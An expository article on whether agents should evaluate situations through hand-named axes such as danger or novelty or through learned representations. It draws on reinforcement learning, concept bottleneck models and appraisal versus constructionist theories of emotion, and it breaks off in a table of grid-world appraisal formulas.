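# Hand-specified value dimensions and learned representations in agent design

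## What it means to build an agent's evaluations on named axes

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses an action, and then observes what has changed. Chess programs, delivery robots, and language models that operate computers are all agents. To choose well, an agent needs some internal measure of how good or bad its situation and options are. The variables that hold this measure make up its evaluative state.

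Designers can build an agent's evaluative state in two broad ways. They can pick a few dimensions before training, called predefined axes, name them (danger, progress, novelty), and route the agent's evaluations through them. Or they can specify a goal and let training determine what the internal variables stand for, which produces a learned representation, a set of numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning. The case for predefined axes draws on psychology, where several theories describe emotion as evaluation along a few dimensions, and on machine-learning research on models that people can inspect and correct.

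### Reward and value

Much of the relevant work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that arrives after each step. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, a survey of 52 papers, give the standard formal frame, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function, and a discount γ between 0 and 1. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The value of taking action *a* in state *s* is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

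Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Reward and value can differ. A robot driving to its charger may receive no reward on the way, even though every metre brings it to a state of higher value. The environment or the designer's code supplies the reward, but the agent must estimate value from experience. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent adds the reward it receives to the discounted value of the best next action, then moves its old estimate part of the way towards that sum. In modern agents, a neural network usually produces the estimate. The network's output has a clear meaning, expected future reward, but the layers between input and output are a learned representation.

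### Three separate choices

Debates about named axes often conflate three decisions: whether the evaluative state is one number or several, whether the numbers have names, and whether people or training determine how the agent computes them.

Researchers still disagree about whether an agent needs more than one reward number. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed in 2021 that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence, and pointed out that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted sums cannot select every sensible compromise. Suppose a robot has three policies. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 for each. Someone who insists on at least 3 for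 both wants the third policy, but no weighting will select it. If the weights add up to 1, one of the first two policies always scores at least 5, while the third scores 4. Vamplew and colleagues add that an agent which tracks its objectives separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, because it has been learning about all of them. These arguments support using several numbers but not naming them, since a vector of unnamed quantities would have the same advantages.

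To name a variable is to claim that it tracks something people could identify without looking inside the agent. That claim can be wrong even when a person wrote the formula. The agent in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) moves through small grid worlds and computes six named appraisals at every step. In psychology, an appraisal is an evaluation of an event against one's goals and abilities. Prasad's "certainty" rises as the agent's action probabilities concentrate on one action. "Novelty" measures how far the same probabilities are from an even spread, so it also rises as the agent comes to favour one action, and both are lowest when the probabilities are even. Most people would expect an unfamiliar situation to raise novelty and lower certainty.

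An axis's name also doesn't determine whether its computation is written by hand or learned. Prasad's six formulas are hand-written. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture in 2022 that mixes hand-written and trained parts. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a cost module that outputs one number for the agent's "discomfort". Its intrinsic cost is hard-wired and immutable and covers things like damage to the agent, while its critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, sketch a different mixture, in which a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with its user and environment and outputs a single reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken, and the user's later satisfaction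 could be used to retrain it. The signals have everyday names, but training determines how they combine, and the agent still maximises one number.

### Where axes can sit

What people can do with a named axis depends on where it sits in the agent. Prasad's appraisals enter the reward. In one configuration, which Prasad uses as a model of anxiety, the agent loses reward whenever "coping potential" (one minus the share of all threats currently in view) is low. The six appraisals also feed the critic, the part of the network that estimates value, but not the actor, the part that picks actions. They therefore affect behaviour only through training, and overwriting an appraisal in the finished agent would not change its next move.

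Axes can also be internal affect variables, which the agent computes from its own learning process. Moerland and colleagues stress that designers attach emotions to quantities the agent already has, such as its value estimates or its model of how the world changes, rather than having the agent learn the emotions. The survey separates variables tied to particular resources, such as an energy level the agent must maintain, from variables such as curiosity, which depend on the agent's history and can arise in any environment. Either kind may change how the agent learns, or may only show a human partner the agent's state.

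A language model's evaluations usually come from a reward model, which is trained on human preferences and whose scores are used to train the language model. The reward model may give a single overall score, or score named attributes and then combine them. Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", where a rater approves an action before anyone has seen its consequences. They argue that an agent trained on such ratings cannot discover strategies that the raters fail to appreciate. They prefer signals from the environment, such as a language student's exam results. Their objection is about where the signal comes from and doesn't settle whether rewards should use named attributes, since exam results are a named measure too.

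### The concept bottleneck model

The most thoroughly studied way to force a decision through named variables comes from image classification. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the older idea of having a model first predict concepts that people have specified, then predict the answer from those concepts alone. One model graded arthritis in knee x-rays by first predicting ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another classified birds into 200 species by first predicting 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour.

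The model is a chain of two functions with a layer of named concepts between them. An encoder *g* turns the raw input *x* into *k* numbers, ĉ = g(x), one for each concept. A decision head *f* turns those numbers into the answer, ŷ = f(ĉ). The layer is a bottleneck because the head receives only those numbers. To convert an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to *k* units and add a penalty during training whenever a unit differs from the human label for its concept. The labels are needed only during training, because afterwards the model estimates the concepts itself.

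There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts while the head learns to predict the answer from the true labels, so the head meets the encoder's imperfect estimates only once the model is in use. In sequential training the encoder comes first and the head then learns from its estimates, which lets the head adjust to the encoder's typical mistakes. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

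error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts

where λ is a weight that the designer picks. A large λ approaches sequential training. As λ falls to zero the concept labels stop mattering, and the result is an ordinary network whose middle layer happens to have *k* units. With a small λ, training can reshape the concepts to suit the task.

The design is attractive because people can intervene on individual values. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can replace the model's estimate ĉⱼ with the true value cⱼ and let the head recompute the grade. When the layer holds raw scores instead of probabilities, there is no true score to copy in, so Koh and colleagues set the value near the top or bottom of its range in training. An intervention changes only the model's estimate, not the world. Swelling does not cause arthritis, but it is good evidence of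 arthritis, so correcting the model's estimate of swelling can still improve the grade. If a network predicts the concepts and the answer side by side, people can read the concepts, but overwriting them does not change the answer, because the answer does not depend on them.

Agents can use the same structure. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a concept predictor turns the agent's state into yes-or-no concepts, a policy maps the concepts to an action, and users can correct the concepts while the agent runs. With *k* concepts, the policy can distinguish at most 2ᵏ situations, and it must treat all states with the same concept values alike. This grouping does little harm if each action has nearly the same value across the grouped states under the best policy.

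### Measuring what an axis contains

Whether a list of axes is long enough is a question about information, and researchers state it in terms of mutual information. The starting point is entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy. The suit of a playing card has two, because two well-chosen yes-or-no questions settle it. The mutual information between A and B is the amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A:

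I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

Learning that a card is red removes one of the two bits of uncertainty about its suit, so the mutual information between colour and suit is one bit. Mutual information is zero when two things are independent.

Conditional mutual information, I(A; B | D), is the information B adds about A for someone who already knows D. For someone who knows a card's colour, seeing its face adds one more bit about the suit, and hearing the colour again adds nothing. Now let X be the input to a model, C the true values of the named concepts and Y the correct answer. Then I(Y; X | C) is the information the input adds about the answer once the concepts are known. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that most concept-based models rest on the tacit assumption that this quantity is close to zero. This assumption is called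 completeness, and it means that the named axes contain everything in the input that is needed for the decision.

### A robot with one named axis

A small example shows how the assumption can fail. A robot works among people and must stop if there is danger or if a bystander is upset. Its camera and microphone are good enough to reveal both. Danger and upset occur independently, each half the time. The designers gave the robot an axis for danger but none for upset bystanders, because they did not think of that case.

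| Danger (C) | Bystander upset (U) | Correct action (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | continue |
| no | yes | stop |
| yes | no | stop |
| yes | yes | stop |

The letters C and U come from *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026). C stands for the concepts that designers know and label, and U stands for unlisted concepts that matter to the task. In training, the robot receives its sensor input, a label for danger and the correct action, but never a label for U.

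If every decision depends only on an accurate danger axis, the robot cannot distinguish the cases in the top two rows. The designers could add a residual channel, an unnamed learned path that carries information to the decision alongside the named axes. Training might also encode the bystander's state in the danger axis itself. Correcting that axis by hand could then make the robot's action worse, which Verghese and colleagues call intervention harm.

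### The argument in six premises

The case for building an agent's evaluative state on predefined axes rests on six premises.

1. Evaluation has dimensions that people share and that an agent can use. Appraisal theories, as Moerland and colleagues summarise them, commonly list valence, novelty, goal relevance, goal congruence and coping potential. A rival family of theories starts from core affect, a basic feeling state with only two dimensions, valence (pleasant to unpleasant) and arousal (calm to excited).

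2. A short list of axes covers what matters. Espinosa Zarlenga regards incomplete lists as the normal case, because labels are expensive and designers can rarely identify every important concept beforehand.

3. After training, each axis still means what its name says. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, dispute this on principle: a unit that predicts a concept well may encode other things besides.

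4. Reading or setting an axis gives people understanding and control, as when the radiologist removes a false bone spur.

5. The cost in performance is acceptable. Koh and colleagues found their bottleneck models competitive with ordinary networks on x-rays and birds, two tasks for which experts had already worked out a vocabulary.

6. Reading a learned representation afterwards would not do as well. The usual tool for such reading is a probe, a simple model trained to read a named quantity from a network's internal activity. In the same experiments, probes on ordinary networks recovered the concepts less accurately than the bottleneck models predicted them.

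Some of these premises can fail while others hold. A danger axis may be useful in a robot even if human emotion turns out to have no fixed dimensions, so an engineer needs only the second half of premise 1. Other premises depend on each other. Setting an axis gives dependable control only if the axis means what its name says, so premise 4 depends on premise 3. Repairing a short list can also reduce control. Koh and colleagues warn that once a side channel bypasses the bottleneck, nobody can cleanly intervene on a single concept, because the channel may carry its own version of that concept. Premise 6 affects when to set the axes. If engineers could reliably find danger inside a learned representation after training, and adjust it there, they would have little reason to fix the axes in advance and accept whatever losses premise 5 turns out to involve.

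## Appraisal and constructionist theories of emotion: does evaluation have fixed dimensions?

Premise 1 is that people share a set of dimensions on which they evaluate events, and that an agent can use those dimensions. Psychologists have argued about the first part for decades. Appraisal theorists hold that people judge an event by criteria such as whether they expected it, whether it helps or hinders their goals, and whether they can do anything about it, and that these judgments shape the emotion. Constructionists hold that people build an emotion out of a vaguer bodily feeling, using concepts they have learned from those around them. Both camps use dimensions, but they disagree about which ones are basic, how many there are, and whether words like "anger" and "fear" name anything fixed.

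### Lists of appraisals

William James argued in 1884 that bodily changes follow directly from perceiving something, and that emotion is the feeling of those changes. The psychologist Magda Arnold introduced the term "appraisal" in 1960 to explain what James had left out. Brosch (2013), in *Comment*, describes the objection that perceiving a bear isn't enough to set off a physical reaction, because the perceiver must first register, at least minimally, that the bear matters. Arnold thought of appraisal as fast and automatic, closer to a reflex than to a considered opinion.

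By the 1980s several psychologists had turned this idea into lists of dimensions. Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth proposed eight: pleasantness, anticipated effort, attentional activity, certainty, responsibility, control, legitimacy and perceived obstacle. They asked people to recall times when they had felt particular emotions and to rate each situation on these dimensions. The ratings yielded six independent dimensions, four of which matched the proposal (pleasantness, effort, attention and certainty). The other two combined responsibility and control in ways Smith and Ellsworth had not anticipated. One was whether the person or someone else was responsible, and the other was how far circumstances controlled the situation.

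The handbook chapter *Appraisal Processes in Emotion* compares this list with those of Nico Frijda, Ira Roseman and Klaus Scherer. All four include some form of certainty and some form of agency, meaning who or what caused the event. The lists differ more on novelty. Frijda includes "change" and "familiarity", Smith and Ellsworth include "attentional activity", a slightly different concept, and Roseman's 1984 list has no equivalent.

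Rating studies can find only dimensions for which the researchers supplied scales, so they miss anything else people care about. They also collect ratings on scales that people would never apply spontaneously.

Scherer's theory also gives appraisal an order. A person first checks whether an event is relevant, then what it implies, then whether she can cope with it, and finally how it fits with her own standards and those of her society. Each check has parts. For example, Penn State's textbook chapter *Cognitive Appraisal Theory* divides the implications check into cause, probability of outcomes, goal conduciveness and urgency, in that order. Some physiological evidence fits the idea that simple checks come before demanding ones. According to Brosch, researchers have measured electrical markers of novelty and pleasantness about 100 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, and markers of goal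 congruence at 400 to 450 milliseconds.

Suppose an airline cancels a flight an hour before departure. One passenger is on her way to a job interview, and another to a family visit she has been dreading.

| Check | Flying to an interview | Flying to a dreaded visit |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | sudden | sudden |
| Goal relevance | high | high |
| Cause | the airline | the airline |
| Likely outcome | she misses the interview | she misses the visit |
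| Goal conduciveness | obstructs her goal | serves her goal |
| Urgency | she must rebook within minutes | none |
| Coping potential | good, since a later flight has seats | hardly matters |
| Fit with norms | the airline knew yesterday and kept quiet | the same, but she minds less |

The first passenger is angry and the second is relieved, although they heard the same announcement. Small changes to the table change the emotion. Appraisal researchers predict that an obstacle people can control produces anger and one they can't control produces fear, so if the later flight fills up, the first passenger's anger may turn to fear. People also repeat the checks, so if she remembers ignoring an email that warned of the cancellation, the airline is no longer the only cause, and she may start to feel guilty.

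In *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*, Ortony, Clore and Collins sort emotions by what a person is reacting to: an event, an action for which someone is responsible, or an object. At the gate, the cancellation is an undesirable event and produces distress. The airline's silence is a blameworthy action and produces reproach. Distress and reproach together make anger. Disliking the terminal's plastic seats is a reaction to an object. Their model, known as OCC, is a branching tree with different variables on different branches, whereas Smith and Ellsworth use one set of scales for all emotions. Ortony and colleagues set aside bodily feelings, facial expressions and behaviour as poor guides to which emotion someone has. They also show how a programmer could formalise the tree, which helps explain its appeal to designers of software agents.

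Appraisal theorists also differ about what happens after the checks. Moors (2017), in *Integration of Two Skeptical Emotion Theories*, distinguishes discrete and dimensional versions of appraisal theory. In the discrete version, the mind condenses several values (relevant, obstructive, hard to control) into one summary, danger, which triggers a ready-made emotion, fear. The dimensional version has no ready-made emotions and uses the dimensions themselves to describe how emotional episodes vary. Brosch writes that most appraisal theorists would accept that there are as many emotional states as there are patterns of appraisal. A designer who gives an agent a single danger axis is copying the discrete version, while separate axes for controllability and goal conduciveness would be closer to the dimensional one.

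### Emotions as constructions

James Russell's theory starts from core affect, a basic feeling state with two dimensions, valence and arousal. In Russell's theory, an event first changes how good or bad and how activated a person feels. She attributes the change to something, appraises that thing by much the same criteria that appraisal theorists use, and may then notice that the whole episode resembles her prototype of some emotion. When the announcement comes, the interview passenger feels bad and keyed up, which could equally be the start of fear, embarrassment or anger. It becomes anger when she connects the feeling to the airline and the episode matches her prototype of anger, without any dedicated anger mechanism tying the parts together.

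Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion gives concepts a larger role. It holds that the brain is always using concepts learned from past experience to work out what its sensations are, what caused them and what to do about them. When it uses an emotion concept, the result is an instance of that emotion. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations* (Siegel, Sands et al., 2018), which Barrett co-wrote, gives some occasions for anger: a driver cuts you off, your partner has been unfaithful, a restaurant serves you overcooked fish. In the paper's view, these episodes need not share any physical pattern. People treat them as alike for some purpose and collectively agree on where the category ends. Another culture could therefore draw the boundary elsewhere, and every child has to learn where it lies.

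Moors compares theories of emotion with the history of water and air. Scientists kept water as a category because it turned out to be H₂O, but they stopped treating air as a fundamental material when it turned out to be a mixture, and studied its gases instead. Older theories treat emotion like water, while Russell's treats it like air. Both views are compatible with dimensions, since even a theory that denies that anger is a scientific kind can describe every angry person by valence and arousal.

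### What still divides them

Brosch argues that the appraisal and constructionist camps disagree less than their polemics imply. Both reject the idea of built-in emotion modules, each with its own trigger. Both hold that emotions are built from psychological parts that also serve other functions, and both give context a large role. Scherer goes further, arguing that nearly every major theorist accepts that an emotional episode includes evaluation, bodily change, expression, a tendency to act, feeling and sometimes labelling, and that the schools differ mostly over which part they study. He even doubts that the number of dimensions in core affect matters much to the theories' predictions, though it matters a great deal to someone choosing axes for an agent.

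OCC shows that appraisal and constructionist theories overlap. Gerald Clore and Andrew Ortony themselves presented it as a theory of psychological construction in 2013. In their reading, appraisals describe the structure of the situation a person takes herself to be in, and need not cause the emotion. Siegel and colleagues accordingly class descriptive appraisal theories of this kind as constructionist. They class theories in which appraisals cause emotions as "classical", along with the theory that a few basic emotions are innate. Brosch had objected to that kind of sorting five years earlier, arguing that it divides appraisal theory by its fringe positions and overlooks what most appraisal theorists share.

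Brosch thinks the real disagreement is about the body. Appraisal theorists hold that a quick first appraisal makes the passenger's heart race, so her racing heart already carries information about the cancellation, and it prepares her to deal with it. Constructionists hold that the change in her body has no specific emotional meaning until she interprets it in light of the situation.

### The search for bodily signatures

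If anger and fear are fixed kinds, each might have its own pattern of bodily changes. Barrett and Westlin (2021) describe the hypothesis that instances of an emotion are so similar that an observer could identify it from coordinated changes in physiology, face, posture and voice.

Siegel and colleagues tested the physiological part. They pooled 202 laboratory studies in which researchers induced emotions in healthy adults while measuring the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate, blood pressure and sweating. On average, 59.4% of the measures increased during the emotions, but the pattern of increases did not clearly separate one emotion from another. In one of these studies, a 1957 experiment by Joseph Schachter, heart rate rose strongly in anger (an effect size of 1.24) and in fear (1.74), and diastolic blood pressure rose almost equally in both (0.35 and 0.33). Results for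 the same emotion also varied widely between studies. For 54% of the effects, at least 30% of the variability was beyond what sampling error would produce, and the method of induction, such as films or imagined scenes, explained little of it.

Robert Levenson defends signatures by arguing that laboratory methods such as showing photographs are too weak, and that signatures appear when the emotion is strong. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* draws on Sylvia Kreibig's review of 134 studies. She found that anger moved many measures in a consistent direction, raising heart rate and lowering its variability. That consistency isn't enough for a signature, because other emotions can change heart rate the same way. Siegel and colleagues also object that the appeal to weak stimuli and noise makes the classical view very hard to refute. They predict that one person's angry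 episodes will differ according to what each situation demands, but their own evidence consists of pooled group averages, which can't show that.

Brain imaging studies have led to a similar disagreement. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (2015) describes patterns for anger, sadness, fear, disgust and happiness, spread across networks that also serve attention and memory. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (2020) criticises this approach, in which researchers pick the categories, choose films or stories that separate them as sharply as possible, label the recordings and train a classifier to recover the labels. A successful classifier shows that the labels can be recovered, but the brain might sort the same episodes quite differently. The same doubt applies to probes that read named quantities from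 artificial networks.

One way round the problem is to look for bodily states without labelling the data by intended emotion. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (2022) did this with older adults who watched emotional film clips. Some autonomic states were more common during certain clips, but everyone saw the clips in the same order, so fatigue may account for part of this pattern. Frye and Lindquist's review of the imaging work points to a further difficulty: even closely matched experiences of one emotion involve different network patterns in different people.

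This evidence counts against anger and fear as bodily kinds, but much less against dimensions. A theory in which appraisals combine freely predicts that episodes called "anger" will differ, because a person can be angry with or without control over the outcome. A fair test of that theory using bodily recordings would sort them by how controllable each person found the event, but the studies in the pool sorted them by emotion word. Siegel and colleagues also say they left the nature of affect, meaning pleasure and arousal, for a separate report. Their meta-analysis therefore does not directly test either family's dimensions.

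### How well appraisals predict emotions

The largest body of evidence on the dimensions comes from questionnaires. In *Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions*, Yeo and Ong (2024) combined 2,634 effect sizes from 309 studies, covering 47 appraisals and 63 emotions. Of the links that theorists had predicted, 75.0% were statistically significant, with an average correlation of 0.33. They also report many links that nobody had predicted, with an average correlation of 0.27.

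A correlation of 0.33 means that one appraisal accounts for about 11% of the variation in an emotion. That is respectable, since theorists never expected a single appraisal to explain an emotion alone. The bigger problem is that the links they didn't predict are nearly as strong as the ones they did. Theorists have therefore been better at identifying appraisals that matter than at predicting which ones matter for which emotion. The evidence is also incomplete, because the studies covered 853 of the 2,961 possible pairs of 47 appraisals and 63 emotions.

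Yeo and Ong also found 47 distinct appraisals in use and offer a condensed set of 24, four times as many as Smith and Ellsworth recovered. Some of the growth comes from the variety of settings studied. In different studies, students rated their control over a tennis class, patients rated the threat from an illness, and customers judged whether a company treated them fairly. Researchers often wrote their own scales for these settings.

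A constructionist can accept every one of these correlations. Most of the studies asked people to rate both the appraisal and the emotion, and the two may be linked by meaning. Part of what English speakers mean by "guilt" is that one thinks oneself responsible. A correlation between guilt and responsibility might therefore be evidence about the concept of guilt without showing what produces the feeling.

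Appraisal researchers answer with experiments and daily-life studies. Moors lists experiments that changed people's appraisals through real events, films, written scenarios or word priming and then measured the emotional response. In *Appraisal-emotion relationships in daily life* (2008), Nezlek, Vansteelandt and colleagues had 33 people record their appraisals and emotions nine times a day for two weeks. The appraisal-emotion pairs that theory predicted were more strongly related than other pairs. Daily reports avoid the distortions of long-term memory, although the same person still supplies both ratings.

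Tracking appraisals and feelings over time gives better evidence about cause. *The Dynamic Interplay between Appraisal and Core Affect in Daily Life* tested whether an appraisal at one moment predicted a change in valence or arousal by the next. People who judged an event advantageous, or who expected things to turn out well, felt more pleasant later. Contrary to expectation, judging an event relevant to one's goals did not predict a rise in arousal, and judging that someone else had caused an event predicted feeling calmer and more pleasant. The study also shows that the two vocabularies conflict little in practice, since it uses appraisals to predict changes in core affect.

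### Counting the dimensions

Skerry and Saxe (2015) directly tested the two kinds of dimension against each other in *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features*. They wrote 200 short stories, each meant to convey one of 20 emotions. In one, a traveller lands after an 18-hour flight, waits two nights at the airport for her bags, and learns that the airline has lost them and won't compensate her. Online readers choosing among the 20 emotions picked the intended one 65% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance.

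Skerry and Saxe then described each story in three ways, using ratings from other readers. The first used two dimensions, valence and arousal. The second used six, one for each basic emotion. The third used 38 features taken from appraisal theory, such as "Did someone cause this situation intentionally, or did it occur by accident?" They trained a classifier on each type of description and tested it on stories it had not seen. The classifier trained on the 38 features identified the emotion 57% of the time, which was much more accurate than the one trained on valence and arousal and slightly more accurate than the one trained on the six basic emotions.

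To collect the brain data, Skerry and Saxe scanned 22 people as they read the stories. For each of the 190 pairs of emotions, they measured how different the brain activity was and how far apart the two emotions lay in each of the three descriptions. They then correlated the brain distances with the distances from each description. Having more dimensions gives a description no automatic advantage in this comparison, because no parameters are fitted. In two parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in reasoning about other minds, the appraisal distances matched the brain distances better than those from the other two descriptions did, though the correlations were modest, at 0.28 and 0.21.

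The result favours appraisals as a description of how people understand each other's emotions. The participants were reading about Caitlin's lost luggage, not reacting to losing their own. Skerry and Saxe think it plausible that people's intuitive theory of emotion is roughly accurate and draws on their own experience, but they didn't test that. Saxe (2017) builds on the same idea, arguing that people infer fine-grained emotions from how someone interprets events in light of her goals, beliefs and values, while facial expressions carry only coarse and ambiguous information. A constructionist would say that this way of understanding emotions is what an emotion concept is. The comparison also doesn't show that valence is dispensable, because the winning set of 38 features included it in the form of pleasantness and consistency with goals.

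In 2017, Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner showed people 2,185 short videos and collected reports of the emotions the viewers themselves felt. Analysing 34 emotion words, they concluded that 27 dimensions were needed, with smooth gradients between neighbouring emotions such as anxiety and fear. They also collected ratings on 14 scales drawn from appraisal and affect theories, including valence, arousal, control, certainty and fairness, and found that the emotion words captured people's reports better than the scales did. This appears to weaken the case for a short list of dimensions, though the analysis could not have found more than 34 because it used only 34 words. Constructionists can also object that the result maps the emotion vocabulary of American English speakers.

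Studies of emotion words in many languages suggest that people need at least power and novelty as dimensions besides valence and arousal. In several of those studies, power accounted for more of the differences between emotions than arousal did. Scherer doubts that power could emerge from a space that contains only valence and arousal. Russell and Barrett can answer that core affect is a raw feeling more basic than language, so studies of words don't measure it. But that reply also weakens the original case for two dimensions, since much of its evidence came from words.

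Brain imaging hasn't settled whether evaluation has fixed dimensions either. Mattek, Burr and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI*, found that four dimensions (valence, arousal, positivity and negativity) described their data better than any two. Separate dimensions for positivity and negativity can distinguish mixed feelings from indifference, which a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant can't. The review *Naturalistic Stimuli in Affective Neuroimaging* questions whether valence and arousal are each a single dimension. "Arousal", for example, can refer to muscle tension or to how alert the cortex is.

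The 2025 imaging study *Dynamic brain connectivity predicts emotional arousal during naturalistic movie-watching* found that connectivity between brain regions predicted viewers' arousal during films, but had no comparable success with valence. One explanation discussed in the paper is that valence depends on context. The pleasure of Sherlock's banter with Watson may differ in kind from the pleasure of watching a football team win, even if viewers give both the same rating. If so, valence, which nearly every theory includes as a dimension, would summarize several different states.

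Philip Kragel's laboratory treats the question as one about compression. It studies how the brain reduces complicated emotional events to an efficient code, much as an artificial network does with its data (Emory University, 2026). On this view, the disagreement between counts of 2, 6, 27 and 38 is less of a problem, because the number of dimensions kept depends on what one needs to recover from the code. Two may be enough to predict whether someone will feel better in an hour, but telling disappointment from anger takes more.

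### Across cultures

If the dimensions are shared, they should apply in every culture. In 1997, Scherer asked people in several regions of the world to recall emotional events and answer the same questions about each. Penn State's *Positive Emotions* reports that joy was the only emotion with the same profile in every region on all eight dimensions. Moral judgements varied noticeably, with African respondents rating events as more immoral than others did across emotions. According to the same text, a common interpretation is that simple appraisals such as novelty and pleasantness evolved early and may be universal, while judgements of immorality and responsibility evolved later and differ between cultures.

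People from different countries can rate the same event differently while judging it on the same dimensions. Two passengers may disagree about whether an airline that cancels a flight without warning has done something wrong, while both care whether it has. Scherer's comparison shows that people use the same scale differently. It can't show whether some of them also judge the event on a further dimension, such as whether it has shamed their family, because everyone answered the same questions. Researchers who choose the dimensions in advance are likely to find those dimensions.

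Appraisals also seem to have different consequences in different cultures. *Exploring Cultural Influences in the Associations Between Emotion Regulation and Mental Health*, a 2026 review of East Asian and Western samples, includes a study in which seeing a stressful event as a loss was associated with anxiety among East Asian participants but not Western ones. Other associations, such as the one between a positive view of the future and mental health, held in both groups. The review concerns mental health more than momentary emotion, so it bears on premise 1 only indirectly. Still, it suggests that even when people share an axis, the outcomes associated with it may depend partly on culture.

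The human evidence supports a weak version of the first half of the premise. People in many places evaluate events by pleasantness, goals, certainty, control and responsibility, and these judgements correlate with their emotions. But researchers have not agreed on which dimensions to include or how many there are, and there is little evidence that any proposed set corresponds to basic dimensions in the brain or body.

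### From people to agents

Even if Barrett is right and human emotion has no fixed categories, the designer of an agent that rebooks stranded passengers can still give it an urgency dimension, defined as the time left before the last usable flight departs. The dimension is justified only if tests show that the agent does its job better with it. Similarly, a programmer can implement OCC's tree whether or not anyone's brain contains one.

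If the designer stipulates the dimensions, however, psychology is no longer a reason to choose urgency over anything else. The designer needs another reason, such as better decisions or easier correction. A name borrowed from psychology can also lead readers to expect something the formula doesn't compute, as with the grid-world agent whose "novelty" rises as its own choices become more predictable.

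The reverse argument, from the success of appraisals in people to their success in agents, is harder to make. Skerry and Saxe scored their features by how well they recovered an emotion word. With 20 equally likely emotions, naming the right one takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. A rebooking agent that must find the best of 500 itineraries needs about 9 bits and, more importantly, different information. Two passengers may have identical appraisals of the same cancellation, both angry at the airline and sure of missing an interview, but only one holds a visa for the country where the next flight connects. In the notation introduced earlier, I(Y; X | C) can be close to zero when Y is how the passenger feels and large when Y is which flight to book.

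The designer could let the agent see visas and timetables directly and use the appraisals only to represent how well things are going. The appraisal dimensions would then have to represent much less, and their role would be closer to the one appraisals play in people, who don't plan a journey from their feelings alone. However, much of the agent's decision would no longer go through named dimensions.

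In appraisal theory, goal conduciveness is the result of an evaluation. Moors notes that the theory does not restrict how a person reaches that result, whether by working it out step by step or by recalling it from a similar occasion. A passenger who knows at once that a cancelled flight ruins an interview is drawing on years of experience with airports and employers. An agent needs an equivalent, and in most cases training will have to provide it, so a named dimension may depend on a large, unnamed learned representation.

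The human evidence does give designers a vocabulary. People who read a few lines about Caitlin's luggage can usually say how she feels, and appraisal features reproduce much of their judgement. An agent that reports "this blocks the goal and I can't fix it" is speaking in terms its users already apply to each other. This only supports using these terms to communicate, and it would hold even if the agent computed its decisions in some other way.

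The appraisal lists also come from a particular sample of situations. Smith and Ellsworth asked people about times they had felt an emotion, so their dimensions are the ones that distinguish emotional occasions from each other. An agent mostly compares options that wouldn't stir emotion in anyone, and some distinctions that matter little in human emotion can determine which option it should choose. For example, before the rebooking agent gives up a passenger's original ticket, it should know whether the step can be undone and whether she has authorised it, but neither question is among Smith and Ellsworth's six dimensions.

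## Reinforcement learning and language agents with named axes

The second half of premise 1 is that an agent can use the dimensions on which people evaluate events. A working agent that has these dimensions is only weak evidence for this. It should also do better than a similar agent without them, and the improvement should come from the dimensions rather than from another design change.

### From appraisal to formula

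Appraisal theorists describe what people evaluate but seldom say how to calculate it. Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch faced this problem when they built EMA (EMotion and Adaptation), a program that simulates a person's emotions as a situation unfolds. They note that the theory leaves a modeller "considerable freedom" in turning its requirements into a working system (Marsella and Gratch, 2009).

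EMA derives its appraisals from a planner. It records the agent's beliefs, goals and plans, along with each outcome's probability and utility, meaning how much someone gains or loses by it. An outcome is relevant if its utility for some agent isn't zero, desirable if its utility is positive, and controllable if the agent's own actions could change it. The appraisals then influence how the agent copes. According to *Computationally Modeling Human Emotion*, a later article about EMA, the agent prefers to act or plan when control is high, and turns to resignation or wishful thinking when nobody seems able to change the outcome.

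EMA derives its appraisals from utilities and probabilities it already has, so they add no information about the world, but they give the parts of the program a common summary. In one training scenario, a visitor arrives at the scene of an accident and asks a simulated soldier, "What happened here?" The most recent event is the visitor's arrival, but the soldier's language routines use the appraisals to pick the event that matters most to him, so he describes the accident.

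The grid-world agents in Prasad's study of disorder-like behaviour have no planner, so their six appraisals are computed from distances, action probabilities, the threats in view and one prediction error.

| Appraisal | What the formula measures |
|---|---|
| Motivational relevance | closeness to the goal, counted in squares |
| Goal congruence | closeness to the goal in a straight line |
| Certainty | how far the action probabilities favour one action |
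| Novelty | how far the action probabilities are from even |
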